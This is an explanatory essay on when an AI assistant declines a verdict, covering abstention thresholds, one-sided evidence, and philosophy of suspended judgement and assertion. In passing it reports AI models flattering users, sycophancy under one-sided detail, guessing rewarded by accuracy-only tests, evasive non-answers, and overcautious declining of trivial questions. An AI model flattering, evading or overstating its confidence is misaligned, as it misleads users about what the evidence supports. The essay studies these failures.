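# When an AI assistant should decline to give a verdict the user wants

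## What does declining to conclude mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. People use them to look things up, write code and get advice about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found requests for such advice in roughly 6 per cent of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant.

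Someone who asks for advice often wants a verdict, a definite answer such as "yes", "no", "guilty", or "leave him". Sometimes the evidence does not support one. An assistant declines to conclude when it tells the user so, explains why, and still helps.

- **Case 1.** A user describes a run of quarrels. The partner brings up old favours, goes silent for a day, and later insists that the user remembers the argument wrongly. The user asks: "Is my partner manipulative, and should I leave?"
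- **Case 2.** A user describes a new symptom and asks: "Is this cancer?"
- **Case 3.** A user asks whether a supplement works. Some trials found a benefit and others found none.

Each is an undecidable case, meaning nobody can settle the question from the conversation and whatever the assistant can look up. That may change; for example, a test could settle Case 2 within days.

### Five replies to the same question

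In Case 1, an assistant that declines to conclude might write:

> "I can't tell from this whether your partner is manipulative. What you describe could be someone trying to control you or two people who argue badly, and I've only heard your side. It would help to know whether you feel afraid to disagree, and what happens when you raise this on a calm day. You can also ask yourself whether you want to keep living like this, whatever the right word for it is. I can help you think that through."

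Deployed assistants sometimes decline to conclude. Anthropic describes a user who wanted an estimate of their intelligence based on a piece of their writing. Claude Mythos Preview declined, explaining that it had too little information to judge, whereas an earlier Claude model had flattered the user.

A refusal is different. Here the assistant withholds help because of a rule or a risk of harm, whatever the evidence shows:

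> "I'm not able to advise on personal relationships."

No further fact about the quarrels would change that reply. But a refusal and an admission of ignorance can look alike from outside, and researchers have reached different results on how similar they are inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or unsupported, a sensitive or harmful request, and an acceptable version of each. The researchers measured how a model's internal activity shifted between each problem prompt and its acceptable version. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). Signals specific to each kind of refusal emerged mainly in later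 layers.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found nearly the opposite. Models had an internal signal that separated impossible maths and code questions from possible ones, but it lay almost at right angles to the signal behind refusals of harmful requests. The choice of prompts may explain the conflict. Son and colleagues kept only problem prompts that all six of their models refused, whereas Du and Hu studied a kind of question that models often answer anyway. Two refusals may share a mechanism because both end in refusing. Detecting that a question has no answer is an earlier step, and training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little to make it act on that detection.

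Hedging gives a verdict and softens the confidence:

> "It's hard to be certain, but this does sound manipulative, and you'd probably be happier if you left."

An assistant that expresses doubt but still gives a verdict has not declined to conclude, because the user still comes away with an answer. Researchers who test whether models hold back an answer apply the same rule. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that uses physics questions about videos, instructs graders to count a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt and then commits to one. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) instructs graders to count "Most likely red" as an answer too.

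Hedging is also easy to mistake for caution. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 24 short accounts of ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. In 63 of the 72 replies, the model favoured a single reading and hedged it with words like "maybe" or "possibly". The count is rough, because the replies date from March 2025 and only one author coded them. A hedge also differs from a labelled best guess, which an assistant gives on request, marks as a guess, and explains by saying what it is based on and what would change it.

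Evasion means staying vague, despite having a supported view, in order to avoid displeasing someone:

> "Every couple goes through hard times, and only you can know what's right for you."

Whether this reply is evasive depends on what the assistant knows. Suppose the user had added that the partner takes their wages and threatens them. The assistant would then have grounds for a view, at least about the user's safety, and the soothing sentence would hide it. Case 1 as written doesn't support a verdict, so the sentence hides nothing, but it is still a poor reply because it doesn't help the user. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests advice from language models. In one example, a parent of two who has fought with their partner every day for six months asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. "Both options have merit" and "only you can decide" count as failures. To pass, a reply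 has to compare the two options and give concrete signs that favour one over the other, which an assistant can do without saying which is right.

A clarifying question puts the choice off:

> "What happened the last time you argued? Tell me what each of you said, as near as you can."

Asking the user a question makes sense when the answer could change the assistant's reply. After the user responds, the assistant still has to give a verdict or decline.

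Machine-learning researchers call it abstention when a model gives no answer to a question, but they use the term broadly. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, counts expressing uncertainty, offering conflicting conclusions and refusing because of potential harm as abstention. *TRAPSBench* also counts an "evasive non-answer". A model with a high abstention score may therefore be declining to conclude, refusing or evading the question.

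### Suspended judgement

Philosophers have studied the human counterpart under the name of suspended judgement. Friedman (2013) showed in *Suspended Judgment* that suspending judgement takes more than believing neither answer. Few people hold any belief about whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they are not suspending judgement about it until someone raises the question.

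The definition still fails if it also requires the person to have considered the question. Friedman imagines two readers who consider whether her mother once served on the jury in a bank robbery trial. One quickly sees that there is no evidence to go on and suspends judgement. The other begins to work it out, breaks off to talk to a plumber, and forgets the matter. Both have considered the question and lack a belief, but the second has only stopped thinking about it. Friedman concludes that suspending judgement takes an attitude of its own, a kind of committed indecision. A person who suspends judgement can still find one answer more likely, without having decided that it is true.

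Friedman (2024) argues in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question. People believe *that* grass is green, but they would suspend judgement about *whether* it is. They can also suspend judgement about what the earth's core consists of without understanding every substance that might be the answer. Friedman contrasts this with the "null state" of having no view, which demands nothing of anyone. To suspend judgement is to put the question on a "to-answer list", with at least a mild interest in resolving it.

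Matthew McGrath, another philosopher, disputes that last step. His counterexample, in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, is someone who must judge whether a colleague should lose their job and who expects better evidence next week. Fearing a hasty judgement, this person makes themselves stop being curious about the question until then. McGrath thinks they are still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that anyone who has truly lost all interest has slipped back into the null state. For McGrath, suspending judgement is an act of refraining from judgement or, more precisely, postponing it until some condition is met. A juror does this on the judge's instruction. Twitter users failed to do it in 2016 when they saw a photograph of buses in Austin and decided that someone had bussed in the protesters; the buses had come for a conference. In *Being neutral*, McGrath uses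 "agnosticism" for a neutral state of mind that involves no such act.

These distinctions apply to a language model's replies whether or not the model has attitudes. A bare "I don't know" resembles the null state, whereas an assistant that declines to conclude keeps the question open and tells the user what would settle it. McGrath's account suits Case 2, where the assistant can decline to judge until a doctor has examined the symptom. Case 1 has no such event to wait for, so Friedman's list fits better, since the user may keep the question open for months without actively investigating it. Her point about leaning also limits when an assistant can be accused of evasion. An assistant that finds manipulation slightly more likely than not, on thin evidence, can lean toward that conclusion without yet having a supported view to hide.

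### Why a verdict may be unavailable

Verdicts are out of reach for different reasons, and more information cures only some of them.

| Reason | Example | Would more information cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Case 2: nobody has examined the user | Yes, if someone can obtain the facts |
| One-sided account | Case 1: only one partner has spoken | Only if it comes from outside that account |
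| Unsettled science | Case 3: the trials conflict | Only research can, not details from the user |
| Unpredictable future | "Will I regret leaving?" | It improves the odds; time settles the matter |
| The user's own values | "How much unhappiness is this relationship worth?" | Facts inform the choice but cannot make it |

Missing facts are easiest to handle when the user has them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The assistant needs the dog's weight. The paper separates questions like this, which more context would make answerable, from questions that would stay unanswerable whatever detail the user supplied. In Case 2, the missing information can be obtained, but only outside the chat. Symptoms overlap. In the experiments in *Metacognition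 and diagnostic decision-making*, participants had a symptom sheet but still faced a cough that could mean influenza, a cold or COVID-19.

An assistant also has to notice when information is missing. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested four AI platforms on claims for unemployment benefit, where the right step is often to gather more facts. With a standard set-up, in which the model consults retrieved documents, accuracy averaged 15 per cent on claims with insufficient information. When a prompt made the model list the missing information before deciding, accuracy was 89 per cent across all claims. The gap overstates the gain because the two figures cover different sets of claims, but the order of steps still matters because the model looks for missing information before it has an answer to justify.

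A one-sided account, in which only one party describes a conflict, creates a subtler problem because it can feel complete. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, had students read about six legal disputes and predict how many of twenty jurors would side with the plaintiff. Some students saw both sides' arguments, while others saw only one side's and knew it. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, although neither set of arguments added facts to the shared background. Students who saw one side were also more confident than those who saw both. The bias was strongest where both sides had persuasive arguments, as in many quarrels between couples. It shrank considerably when the experimenters had people rate the strength of the absent side.

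That experiment warned people about the gap, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave no warning in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. People who had read only the arguments for one option rated their information as adequate as people who had read both sides did, and they were more confident in their recommendation. Some of them then read the other side's arguments, and about a third of those changed their minds. Reading the other side therefore helps, but people tend to keep their first verdict.

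More detail from one person doesn't replace the other person's account. Anthropic lists "a flood of one-sided detail" among the kinds of pressure that lead its models into sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In Case 1, if the same partner describes a tenth quarrel, the assistant has more detail but still hasn't heard from the other partner.

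In Case 3 the user has nothing to add that would reconcile the trials. The assistant may find on closer reading that the trials tested different doses or different groups of people. If the conflict remains, it can still say firmly that the trials conflict.

*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether a model recognises when the supplied text cannot answer a question, including questions about the future and the user's values. A model told only that last quarter's sales were $10 million should not predict the next quarter's. If told only that inflation is 5 per cent, it should not say what the government ought to do. The rule on forecasts is strict, since a careful forecaster with a longer sales record could offer a range. The rule on what the government ought to do would hold even with more inflation figures, because they cannot determine how to weigh higher prices against lost jobs.

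Most of these reasons apply in Case 1. A recording of every quarrel would supply missing facts and the partner's side, but the user would still have to guess at the future and decide what they are willing to live with.

### Finding, judgement and recommendation

The user in Case 1 asks for three things. Calling someone manipulative is partly a factual finding about what they did and what they meant by it, and partly a moral judgement that they acted wrongly. "Should I leave?" is a request for a recommendation to act. These need different evidence, so an assistant can often supply one while declining another.

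In Case 2, the assistant can make a recommendation without a finding. It cannot tell whether the symptom is cancer, but it may have good grounds to advise seeing a doctor soon, since the visit is worthwhile either way. In Case 3, the assistant could have a finding without a recommendation. If new trials agreed that the supplement has a small benefit, the decision to buy would still depend on the price and on how much the user cares about a small benefit. When the facts are in doubt, the assistant can still make a conditional moral judgement. For example, going silent for a day is unkind if the partner does it to punish, but may not be if the partner does it to calm down. The user knows more than the assistant about the partner's motive.

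In practice, models do separate findings from recommendations, though not always where they should. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares replies from four inexpensive models with the top-voted human comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum. The models recognised many of the same harmful dynamics as the commenters. Yet on the 153 posts where the forum most clearly favoured leaving, many of them about abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended it about half as often. Van Nuenen stresses that the forum is no gold standard, because its voting rewards certainty and advice to leave. Still, doubt about the facts is a weak excuse in the clearest cases. A model that identifies abuse but offers only communication tips is holding back a recommendation that its finding may well support.

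Yuan and colleagues found the reverse fault in 63 of their 72 replies, which recommended an action that, by their coding, presupposed one reading of an ambiguous situation. One user wondered whether a friend who had not repaid a debt was forgetful or avoiding them, and Gemini suggested a direct but gentle conversation. The researchers count this advice as implicitly choosing one reading. That seems too strict, because a gentle conversation is reasonable whether the friend is forgetful or evasive. The advice does not depend on knowing which is true, as advice to end the friendship would.

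## When is the evidence too weak for a verdict?

An assistant usually has some evidence but is not certain, so it must decide whether to state its view as a verdict. Decision theory treats this decision as a bet in which the assistant can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or give no answer. How confident it needs to be before answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The answer threshold

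Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring scheme for tests of language models that makes this comparison exact. The tester picks a number *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

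Because 1 − *t* is positive, this score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. So *t* is the answer threshold, the confidence above which giving a verdict is better than giving none.

Suppose *t* is 0.75. A wrong answer then loses 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper). An assistant that is 60 per cent confident would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. At 80 per cent confidence it would average 0.2 points and should answer.

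Most tests of language models have no such penalty. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the same 60 per cent guess has an expected score of 0.6, and even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue that this helps to explain why models still hallucinate, or make up plausible falsehoods. Developers choose training methods and models partly by their test scores, and models that guess when unsure score higher. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

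A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

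C. K. Chow derived the threshold for pattern recognition tasks, such as sorting images into classes, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects an image, perhaps passing it to a person, when the probability of the most likely class is below a set threshold. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer images. This is guaranteed only if the machine has the right probabilities. If its estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can work better than a single one.

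### Choosing the threshold

Conversely, if a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). Someone still has to choose *L*. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking doesn't determine *L*, because it is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

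Declining can also inconvenience the user, who may have to look for help elsewhere. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty *C* for declining a question that the assistant could have answered, which lowers the threshold to (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). In the paper's main setting, *C* is 2.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Threshold if declining is free | Threshold if declining costs 2 |
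|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Always answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The downside of declining matters a great deal for minor questions and hardly at all for grave ones, so an assistant that is equally cautious about everything will either decline too many trivial questions or answer too many medical ones. Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. They used these choices to give each question its own *L*, the harm a mistake would do. Their formula covers only answerable questions. When the evidence supports no answer, their scheme gives a refusal full marks, although the user may still get no help.

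The two possible verdicts on a yes-or-no question can also need different thresholds. Telling a user in Case 2 that the symptom is harmless, when it is cancer, could cost a life. The opposite mistake causes fear and some needless tests. The assistant should therefore demand more confidence before it reassures than before it warns. (Doctors use a related threshold for starting treatment before they have a diagnosis.)

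An assistant that isn't confident enough to give one answer may be confident enough to give a vaguer one. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that cannot support "September 30" as someone's birthday may have good grounds for "sometime in autumn". They want a model to give the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident. In Case 1, the assistant may not have enough evidence to say "your partner is manipulative", but it has enough to say "going silent for a day after a quarrel is hurting you".

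### Would it help to state the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tried this with four leading models and a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers a question twice, compares the two answers, and replies only if they agree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered every model's score; GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing 1 point per error, the method raised all four scores, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30. At the higher confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had never answered.

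In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that ChatGPT would be ruined as a product if it admitted uncertainty by answering "I don't know" to 30 per cent of queries, a figure he considers conservative. This is a serious point about what companies will tolerate, but it assumes that the assistant sets a high threshold for answering every question and says only "I don't know" when it falls short. A low threshold suits most everyday queries, and an assistant that withholds a verdict can still give the user plenty of help.

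Test scores may be only part of the problem. Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' replies, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident answer to an uncertain one. A new scoring rule for public tests would not remove this incentive to sound confident.

Other researchers have tested whether models follow a stated threshold, with discouraging results. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. With *t* at 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Kalai's larger models did abstain more as *t* rose, so size may matter. However,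 Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that several large models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had reported.

Training might close the gap. Earlier methods fixed one level of caution during training, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to adjust to whatever target the prompt contains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule (Kalai's points multiplied by 1 − *t*), but warns that the rule gives a model an incentive without ensuring that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A tester can compare confidence with results on quiz questions, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate *p* for a quarrel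 between two strangers.

### What a one-sided account is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out *p* from evidence. It starts with a prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence came in, and adjusts it according to how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that in 20 per cent of relationships like the one in Case 1, one partner is manipulating the other, and that a user whose partner is manipulative would give an account like this one with probability 0.9, while a user whose partner merely argues badly would give it with probability 0.6. The second figure is high because people in ordinary bad quarrels also notice the silences and the old grievances, and also tell the story from their own side.

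Among 1,000 such users, 200 would have a manipulative partner, and 180 of those would give the account. So would 480 of the other 800. That makes 660 users who give the account, of whom 180 have a manipulative partner. The vivid, detailed account therefore raises the probability of manipulation by only 7 percentage points, from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent (180/660).

Now suppose the user reports something specific, such as a message in which the partner threatens to cut off their money unless they stop seeing a friend. Suppose also that a user with a manipulative partner would report such a message with probability 0.5, and any other user with probability 0.01. Then 100 of the 200 users with manipulative partners report one, as do 8 of the other 800, so the probability that the partner is manipulative rises to 100/108, or about 93 per cent. Users with manipulative partners are less likely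 to report such a message than to give the general account, but the message is much stronger evidence because other users would hardly ever report one.

The figure of 0.01 has to include the chance that the user misread the message, invented it, or left out the one before it. If that chance were high enough to raise the figure to 0.05, the probability would be about 71 per cent. A specific fact is still only one side's account, though a user who pastes in the whole exchange leaves less room for these errors than one who sums it up.

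The same arithmetic shows why hearing about a tenth quarrel adds little. The general account in the example is 1.5 times as likely if the charge is true (0.9 against 0.6). But ten such accounts from one user are not independent, because the same person chose what to tell and had already decided how the story went. Once a user has described one quarrel this way, a similar description of a second is likely whether or not the partner is manipulative, so it should hardly change the assistant's estimate. An assistant that treated all ten as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and wrongly arrive at about 94 per cent. People find it hard to discount such accounts intuitively. In a study by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, students grew more confident after hearing only one side.

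With a threshold of 75 per cent, a 27 per cent probability that the partner is manipulative is far too low for a "yes". The 73 per cent probability that the partner is not manipulative is also too low for a "no", and a false "no" could keep someone in a harmful relationship. The threatening message would justify a "yes" even with a threshold of 90 per cent.

### May the stakes decide what to believe?

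Under the answer threshold, whether to give a verdict depends on the stakes. Few philosophers object to that, since giving a verdict is an act with consequences. Philosophers disagree over whether the stakes may also affect what a person ought to believe, and therefore when that person ought to suspend judgement.

Evidentialists hold that only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified. W. K. Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. He imagines a shipowner who stifles well-founded doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee later gave evidentialism its standard modern form, which holds that an attitude towards a claim is justified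 if it fits the person's evidence.

The evidentialists' best argument is that the harm a mistake would do has no bearing on what is true. If the user in Case 1 has two children and a shared mortgage, a mistaken verdict would do more damage, but the partner is no more or less likely to be manipulative. Clifford's own example supports them less than it seems to, because much of its force comes from the drowned passengers. Nobody would be shocked if the owner had been equally careless in forming a belief about the colour of the lifeboats.

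William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims conflict. Someone who believed nothing would never be wrong but would miss every truth. Evidence alone cannot settle how to balance the two aims. James added that belief sometimes has to come before the evidence. A person who stays cold until they have proof that someone likes them may prevent that person from ever liking them. This could well apply to Case 1, where the user may get fewer replies by treating every silence as a tactic.

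An evidentialist can reply that this is a reason to *act* trustingly, which people can do while still unsure. James's argument also applies only to beliefs that help make themselves true. Believing that a lump is harmless doesn't make it harmless, and an assistant's opinion of the partner cannot change what the partner did last week.

The modern dispute is about pragmatic encroachment, which Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, defines as the thesis that what someone knows, or may rationally believe, can depend directly on their practical situation, apart from any effect that situation has on the evidence. The usual example is a couple who drive past a bank on a Friday and see long queues. One of them remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If little depends on it, she seems to know that they can come back tomorrow. If a closed bank would make them miss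 a vital payment, many people feel that she doesn't know and ought to check, although her memory is just as good.

Schroeder's argument for the thesis, set out in earlier papers, starts from a puzzle about suspending judgement. Evidence counts either for a claim or against it, so when a little evidence favours the claim, it is hard to see how evidence could be a reason to believe neither answer. Yet a little evidence is plainly not enough for belief. The reason to hold back must come from somewhere else, and Schroeder finds it in how bad each possible error would be. Believing a claim risks believing a falsehood, while suspending judgement guarantees missing the truth. When believing a falsehood would be worse, there is a reason to suspend judgement, and it gets stronger as the difference grows. That reason is weaker when someone has to choose and cannot wait.

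Evidentialists have two replies. One is that suspending judgement, rather than belief, is the attitude that fits thin evidence. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough, which Schroeder's account tries to explain. The other grants that high stakes bear on how to act but denies that they bear on what to believe. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines a version in which high stakes defeat the woman's reason for driving on from the bank, but she still knows that it opens on Saturday.

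Even people who share Schroeder's sympathies find the details hard. Hernandez and Laskowski argue that his account faces a simple objection, and that the way to avoid it is to count further kinds of practical considerations as reasons for or against belief. An evidentialist will see that as a reason to give up the account. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, complains that philosophers have said little about what stakes are, and distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes.

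An assistant can act sensibly without settling the dispute, since both camps allow it to withhold a verdict when an error would do serious harm. They would disagree about how it should describe its own state of mind, and here the evidentialist's separation of evidence from stakes has a practical advantage. Suppose two users give identical accounts of their partners, one after three weeks of dating and the other after twenty years of marriage. If the assistant tells the second user that the signs are weaker, it misreports the evidence. It can instead tell both users the same thing about the signs, then explain to the second why such a large decision calls for stronger evidence. That user can then see how much of the caution comes from the evidence and how much from the stakes, and may weigh the stakes differently.

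### Why not just give a probability?

If the user bears the consequences, perhaps the assistant should not apply a threshold at all. It could give a probability, such as 27 per cent, and let the user decide. According to an old argument, such a number always exists, because anyone can be pressed to name the odds at which they would take either side of a bet, and those odds amount to a probability. On this view, "the evidence doesn't settle it" is only a less informative way of stating a number in the middle.

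The objection is right that a number can be more informative than "I don't know", just as a weather forecast of 30 per cent is more useful than no forecast. But a forecaster has thousands of similar days to learn from, and an assistant in Case 1 has nothing comparable. The 27 per cent came from three invented inputs. The same account gives 7 per cent with a prior of 5 per cent and 60 per cent with a prior of 50 per cent, and nobody has measured which prior is right for this couple. An assistant could always produce a figure, but it would depend more on the assistant's choice of inputs than on anything the user said.

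Choosing a prior also means choosing a group to compare the user with, and no rule picks the correct one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The couple in Case 1 belongs to the group of all couples, the group who quarrel often, and the group in which one partner asks a chatbot whether the other is manipulative. Manipulation may be several times more common in one of these groups than in another. Narrower groups resemble the user more closely but come with less data. People also usually ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative because of quarrels like these, so an assistant that starts from the rate among people who ask, and then adjusts upwards for the quarrels, counts much of the same evidence twice.

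The same probability can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads will put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. Someone who has been handed a bent coin and knows nothing else about it may give the same figure. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate but should change the second's a lot. Case 1 is like the bent coin, since one threatening message would raise the probability from 27 per cent to above 90. A user who hears only "27 per cent" can't tell how easily that figure could change, which they need to know when deciding whether to find out more.

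Even a well-founded probability can be less useful than it looks. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 20 per cent, an assistant that said "20 per cent" to every user with a difficult partner would be perfectly calibrated but would tell none of them anything about their own case. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that gives a false answer every time has no calibration error if it attaches 0 per cent confidence to each one. They suggest that in many applications it would be better to withhold such answers, particularly from people who ignore low-confidence warnings.

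Numbers from language models need further caution. Wang and colleagues asked ten models to state their confidence on a very hard set of exam questions, and on average it differed from the models' actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points. Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), three-quarters of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so hedging carried some information, but far too little for a user to rely on.

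Some of the questions users ask can't be answered with a probability, whatever the evidence. The claim "My partner sent that message" has a probability because it is either true or false. But two people who agreed on every fact might still disagree about whether "manipulative" is the right word. And if an assistant answered "Should I leave?" with "65 per cent", it would be mixing a guess about the partner with its own weighting of loneliness against peace of mind, and the user couldn't separate the two.

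The assistant should give a number when someone has measured it. In Case 2, there may be studies of how often people of the user's age with that symptom turn out to have cancer. The assistant can report the figure, say whom the studies covered, and warn that patients who went to a doctor may differ from people who type a symptom into a chatbot. In Case 3, it can give the size of the effect in each trial. In Case 1, it can say which way it leans, if either, and which facts would change its mind. If the user still wants a figure, a rough range marked as a guess is more honest than "27 per cent", because such an exact figure looks as if someone measured it.

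## What do honesty, helpfulness and autonomy each require?

The user in Case 1 may accept that the evidence is thin and still want an answer. An assistant should be honest with them, help them, and respect their right to run their own life. These aims lead to different arguments about whether to give a verdict, some for and some against.

### Honesty

The argument from honesty has two premises and a conclusion:

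1. Someone who states flatly that a thing is so implies that they have adequate grounds for saying it.
2. In Case 1, the assistant has adequate grounds for neither "yes" nor "no".
3. Either answer would therefore mislead the user about how much the assistant has to go on, even if it happened to be true.

The idea that making a statement implies having grounds for it owes much to the philosopher H. P. Grice. He held that speakers convey more than their words literally mean because listeners assume they are cooperating, which includes not saying things without adequate evidence. Timothy Williamson later proposed a stricter rule, that you should assert something only if you know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for this rule. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. "How do you know?" is a fair reply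 to almost any statement. And many people think it wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket will lose, however small its chance of winning.

The lottery example applies to Case 1. Suppose researchers had found that neither partner is manipulative in 95 per cent of couples who quarrel like this. Under Williamson's rule, the assistant could report that figure but shouldn't say flatly "Your partner isn't manipulative", because the figure describes such couples in general.

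Other philosophers find Williamson's rule too strict. Some require only justified or reasonable belief, and Matthew Weiner requires only truth. A baseless "yes" that happens to be true breaks all of these rules except Weiner's, and even under Weiner's rule a speaker needs evidence to tell which answer is true. Philosophers also disagree about whether assertion has a single rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains. The argument about Case 1 requires no single rule, only that people who hear a flat "yes" assume the speaker has good grounds for it.

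Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, doubt even that. In one example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" is a perfectly good answer, although her chance is only one in four. They think people should say what they believe, and that believing a weakly supported answer can make sense if it is informative enough. On this view, the assistant might answer Case 1 with a flat "no", since the partner has a 73 per cent chance of not being manipulative on the previous section's made-up figures.

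But the lottery answer is harmless because both speakers know that nobody can be sure. Mandelkern and Dorst themselves think that the standard varies with context and drops where everyone can see that little certainty is available. The user in Case 1 may not see that, and might reasonably take a plain "no" to mean that the assistant had recognised something in their account. The assistant can prevent this by saying that its answer is a guess. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows, and that adding "I think" or "probably" replaces this signal with a weaker one.

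The rules of assertion may not strictly apply to software. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn hold that only an agent that others can sanction for breaking those rules can assert anything, and that current chatbots don't qualify. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers calling chatbot output "quasi-assertion" and suggests that people may still gain knowledge from it if it depends reliably on information in the system. If so, it can also mislead them, and a user who leaves a partner because of a baseless "yes" is harmed whether or not that "yes" counts as an assertion.

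### Helpfulness

The argument from helpfulness starts from the user's position:

1. The user has to act, since staying with the partner is also a choice.
2. A verdict would help them choose.
3. The assistant knows more about the matter than they do.
4. An assistant that never commits therefore leaves the whole burden with the person who knows least.

The claim that the assistant knows more is only partly true in Case 1. The assistant has access to far more writing about manipulation than the user will ever read, but the user has lived with the partner and can find out things the assistant can't. The claim is stronger in Case 2, because few people know much about what their symptoms could mean. A verdict also helps only if it is better than the one the user would have reached alone. On the made-up figures, a "yes" would be wrong for nearly three in four of the users who give this account.

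The argument does succeed against an assistant that never commits to anything. Maitra and Weatherson, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, show how someone can properly recommend an action without knowing that it is best. Raj and Nik are starting a business near a river. Raj weighs the risk of a flood, the damage it would do and the cost of the premiums, and correctly concludes that they should buy insurance. But the decision is so close that he would have been wrong had the evidence been slightly different, so he doesn't strictly know that they should. Under Williamson's rule, if Nik asks whether they should get insurance, Raj would have to answer "I don't know" even while he is on the phone buying it. Maitra and Weatherson think this is crazy. One rule they suggest instead is to assert something only if acting as though it were true is the thing to do.

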